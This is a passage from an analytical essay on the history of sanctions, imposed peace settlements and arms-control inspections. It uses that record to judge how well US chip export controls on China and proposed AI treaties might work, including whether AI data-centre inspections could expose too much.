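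Much of the gap comes from how each side defines success. Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions had contributed to a good result, while Pape asked whether they could produce one without force. The first question is more useful to a government that plans to combine sanctions with threats. Elliott and Pape continued the argument in 1998, when Pape published the rejoinder *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. According to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), both supporters and sceptics of sanctions cite the original study because they disagree about whether one success in three is a good record. Drury (1998) reanalysed the data in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* and found statistical problems serious enough to affect the study's policy advice.

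Neither 34% nor 4% is a forecast for the chip controls, because they are mostly a strategic embargo rather than an economic sanction. Pape counts a measure as an economic sanction only if it damages the target's economy to make its government change a policy. A strategic embargo withholds particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in an adversary's armed forces. The chip controls can therefore work without any concession from Beijing, and their success has to be measured by how much delay they cause.

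Pape's explanation for why sanctions fail is more relevant. He argues that nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as the nation's interests, that modern states are good at finding substitutes, and that rulers can shift the hardship onto their opponents or people without political power. China's government has looked for substitutes, but finding one for an advanced chip is much harder than finding a new oil supplier.

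In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) studied a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that American sanctions had failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but had deterred other states from starting them. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law and Washington began to carry it out regularly. After that, states that depended on the United States for trade or protection had too much to lose. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes that sanctions could hardly hurt.

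Counting only the sanctions that were imposed leaves out the states that the threat alone stopped. Suppose, for example, that 20 states are planning to build nuclear weapons. The threat of sanctions stops 15 of them, the other five go ahead, and sanctions then stop one of the five. The imposed sanctions have a success rate of 20%, but the policy stopped 16 of the 20 states. The weakness of this kind of argument is that researchers have to infer what the deterred states would have done without the threat. Miller supports the inference with case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, both of which relied on American protection.

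China resembles the states that sanctions did not stop, because it already has an AI industry and does not depend on the United States for its security. Miller's finding suggests that the threat of sanctions might be enough to deter countries that need American protection and have no frontier AI developer yet, provided the threat came before they had invested much.

### Do terms imposed by outsiders last?

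Studies of ceasefires offer some evidence on whether imposed terms last, though a ceasefire restricts fighting and not technology. *Making and Keeping Peace* (Werner and Yuen 2005) found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail when they resulted from third-party pressure, and more durable when the battles had consistently gone the same way. Werner and Yuen argue that peace is fragile whenever one side thinks it could get better terms by fighting again, and that getting the terms right may matter more than the agreement's rewards and penalties. This fits Sally Marks's complaint that most Germans had not seen clear proof of their defeat in 1918.

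The kind of pressure also seems to matter. Pechenkina (2019), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, examined ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found that those reached under diplomatic pressure tended to break down. Economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Outsiders may choose to intervene in wars that were already easier or harder to settle, so she also compared ceasefires that were as similar as possible except for the pressure, and got the same results. She argues that all pressure leaves somebody dissatisfied with the terms, but only the harshest makes another war not worth fighting. In the model's terms, mild pressure can create a grievance without adding much to C.

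The harshest kind of settlement replaces the defeated government. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) examined peace after every interstate ceasefire between 1914 and 2001, and found that it lasted longer when a foreign power had changed the regime at the end of the war. The benefit faded over time if the victor had installed a puppet government, but not if it had installed a democracy. The strength of the written agreement made almost no difference.

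Other research on regime change reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) draws on cases from the past two centuries and finds that regime change made civil war more likely and did not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening state and its target. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2016) finds that regime change damaged relations between the two states more often than it improved them.

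Both findings could be right. Lo and colleagues studied only the aftermath of wars between states, where regime change often meant total defeat. Downes also counted regime changes that came without such a war. A new government might also avoid war with the country that installed it but still have poor relations with it. Either way, nobody can expect to replace a nuclear power's government to limit its AI, so the finding about 1945-style settlements has little practical use.

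Even an occupier with complete power can provoke resistance if it demands too much. *To Dictate the Peace*, a dissertation on 137 military occupations between 1815 and 2003, describes how burdensome American demands, including the later one to rearm, led Japanese politicians to resist after 1945.

### Inspections that reveal too much

States often can't agree on as much inspection as they need, even if better detection makes cheating less attractive. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating may also learn how to attack it.

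Their model has one state that might arm and another that wants to stop it. In slightly simplified notation, an agreement without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, k is the cost of the attempt, and W − V is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. The factor δ discounts future gains. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

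Unlike in the simpler model above, a target that cheats loses its reward even if it succeeds, because its rival then learns about the new weapons. In another invented example, λ is 10%, k is 2, W − V is 100, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If the rival detects 5% of unfinished attempts, the agreement has to save the two states about 55 units to hold. If it detects 50%, about 15 units is enough. Better detection therefore reduces the reward needed to keep the target from cheating.

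Inspections can raise the detection rate, but the agreement then holds only if they don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by complying. One side needs a minimum level of openness to be reassured, and the other can safely allow only up to a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this problem, the two states could always reach an agreement by adding more inspection, however tempting it was to cheat.

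Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the organisation that hid the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly to protect the regime, while American officials thought it was hiding weapons.

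They also reject the common explanation that Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it. This finding conflicts with what Saddam told his American interrogators. But he was a prisoner with reasons to present himself well, so Koblentz's evidence from the regime's recordings probably deserves more weight, though Saddam may have had both motives.

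The same trade-off helps explain which weapons states managed to limit between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them, and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused. Its naval leaders feared that inspectors would discover what one admiralty figure called the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have made Britain's promise to defend France look worthless.

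Careful design can sometimes limit the secrets that inspections expose. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides settled for narrower rights. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A neutral inspectorate could also keep each side's secrets from the other if both trusted it, but after Iraq, governments have good reason to question whom inspectors really work for.

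### Would AI inspections expose too much?

AI is a mixed case. Private companies own many of the largest data centres, so inspectors would see fewer military secrets there than at an army base. But the same chips can serve a hospital, a weapons laboratory or a forbidden training run. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. To do this for AI, inspectors would probably have to look at what the chips are doing, which could reveal a company's code or model weights.

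*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is fairly optimistic. It reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement and finds that the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure. Weaker systems did fail, most seriously the early nuclear safeguards, which repeatedly missed undeclared sites. Baker's figures don't include undiscovered failures, and the strong systems have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating.

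Baker argues that states could make checking AI chips no harder than the checks they have already managed for nuclear weapons. They would first need an affordable way to inspect a chip's work without exposing private data. He also recommends starting with a limited inspection system that governments could quickly expand, since every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so states could conceivably agree to share lists of their data centres.

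That comparison is less reassuring if a rival has said it might bomb data centres, because a government could then reasonably see an inspector's list of them as a list of targets. The bombing of Iran in 2025 will add to this fear, since inspectors had been visiting some of the plants for years. The inspections may not have helped the attackers much, because they already knew where the plants were, but other governments will notice that opening the sites to inspectors did not protect them.

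### The conditions compared

The table below applies seven conditions to four historical restrictions and to today's chip controls. The entries are judgements, and historians would dispute some of them.

| Condition | Germany after 1919 | Germany and Japan after 1945 | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Soviet bloc under CoCom | China under chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection in time | Often, until 1927 | Probably | Yes, but slow | Often too late | Partial |
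| Will to punish | Fading after 1925 | Strong | Strong | Uneven | Growing, mainly against traders |
| Unity among senders | Weak | Strong in the West | Strong at first | Partial | Partial |
| Reciprocal limits | Promised, not delivered | No | No | No | No |
| Benefits for compliance | Some | Large | Promised, but doubtful | Few | None defined |
| Route to relief | Yes, by negotiation | Yes | On paper | None defined | None defined |
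| Weak domestic lobby for defiance | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Result | Evasion, then open defiance | Held until the victors relaxed most limits | Weapons gone, but suspicion led to war | Leaks, but a lasting lag | Smuggling, but a large shortage |

No single condition distinguishes the restrictions that held from those that failed. Germany rearmed after 1919 even though it had a way to get its restrictions eased, while Iraq's weapons programmes ended even though it had hardly any way to do so.

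### Where the cases conflict

Detection is less decisive than it is in the model. Coe and Vaynman count inspection in Germany as a success because British and French officials believed at the time that the inspections worked. But those officials were judging what inspectors could see inside Germany, not the secret work abroad. Inspectors also reported serious breaches that the Allies did little about.

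A state that knows about a violation may still choose not to punish it. Kaplow (2015), in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, notes that states that break treaties often face sanctions or even attack, but that the punishing state almost always decides for itself whether to act. It may prefer to keep the evidence secret. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicity can weaken a set of rules by showing how many states break them and by making each breach look more threatening to others. This may be a good reason for silence in some cases, but the Allies' silence about Germany also meant that their voters had little reason to support enforcement.

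Iraq and the 1945 settlements with Germany and Japan give conflicting evidence on whether a target needs to gain from complying. Iraq gave up its weapons with little prospect of relief, which suggests that fear and intrusive inspection can be enough to disarm a target, though they did not produce a stable settlement. West Germany and Japan, which received American protection as part of the bargain, kept their nuclear promises for decades after the occupations ended. Rewards may therefore matter more for keeping a target compliant once the pressure eases than for getting it to comply at first.

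None of these cases involved reciprocal limits, so they can't show whether such limits help. The nearest evidence comes from the interwar naval treaties, which limited all the powers that signed them and restrained the building of large warships for over a decade. However, those powers had negotiated the limits themselves, though Japan resented its smaller share and eventually left. This is a serious gap in the evidence for an AI treaty, because proposals such as the MIRI draft rely on the United States accepting the limits it would impose on others.

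Unity among the countries imposing a restriction seems to matter most when an outside country could supply the forbidden goods. Weimar Germany could turn to the Soviet Union, as Russia can turn to China today. No outside country makes chips as good as Nvidia's, which helps explain why American controls have caused a shortage in China despite quarrels with the Netherlands and Japan. This advantage will shrink as China's own chips improve.

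CoCom and the chip controls also differ from the other cases because an embargo works if sellers obey it, whereas a ban on research works only if the target does. The model therefore applies better to a trader who smuggles servers than to Beijing, which does not risk an American prison sentence. One trader, mentioned earlier, made about $53 million by reselling hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that hiding the trade costs him $3 million, that honest business would earn him $5 million, and that getting caught would cost him $50 million on top of the lost $53 million. With a 25% chance of getting caught, smuggling would earn him about $24 million on average. To deter him, Washington would have to raise the $50 million penalty to about $127 million or the chance of catching him to about 44%. A long prison sentence could make up much of that penalty, but only for people whom American courts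 can reach.

The Chinese government must instead decide whether to keep funding domestic chips and how far to restrict imports. Several conditions that might influence that decision are missing. The chipmakers who profit from the controls have also got their way more often than the AI developers, who would gain from a settlement.

A clear route to relief would give the developers a better argument. Miller (2019), writing about nuclear sanctions for the think tank CNAS, recommends prompt and meaningful relief that doesn't depend on the target also giving way in unrelated disputes. Washington would have trouble promising such relief. In a roundtable on Miller's work from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, one contributor pointed out that American presidents can be tempted to abandon commitments made by the other party, as Trump did with the Iran deal.

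The chip controls don't specify what China would have to do to have them lifted. China can win concessions by holding back minerals, but no one has offered it anything comparable for limiting its own AI developers.
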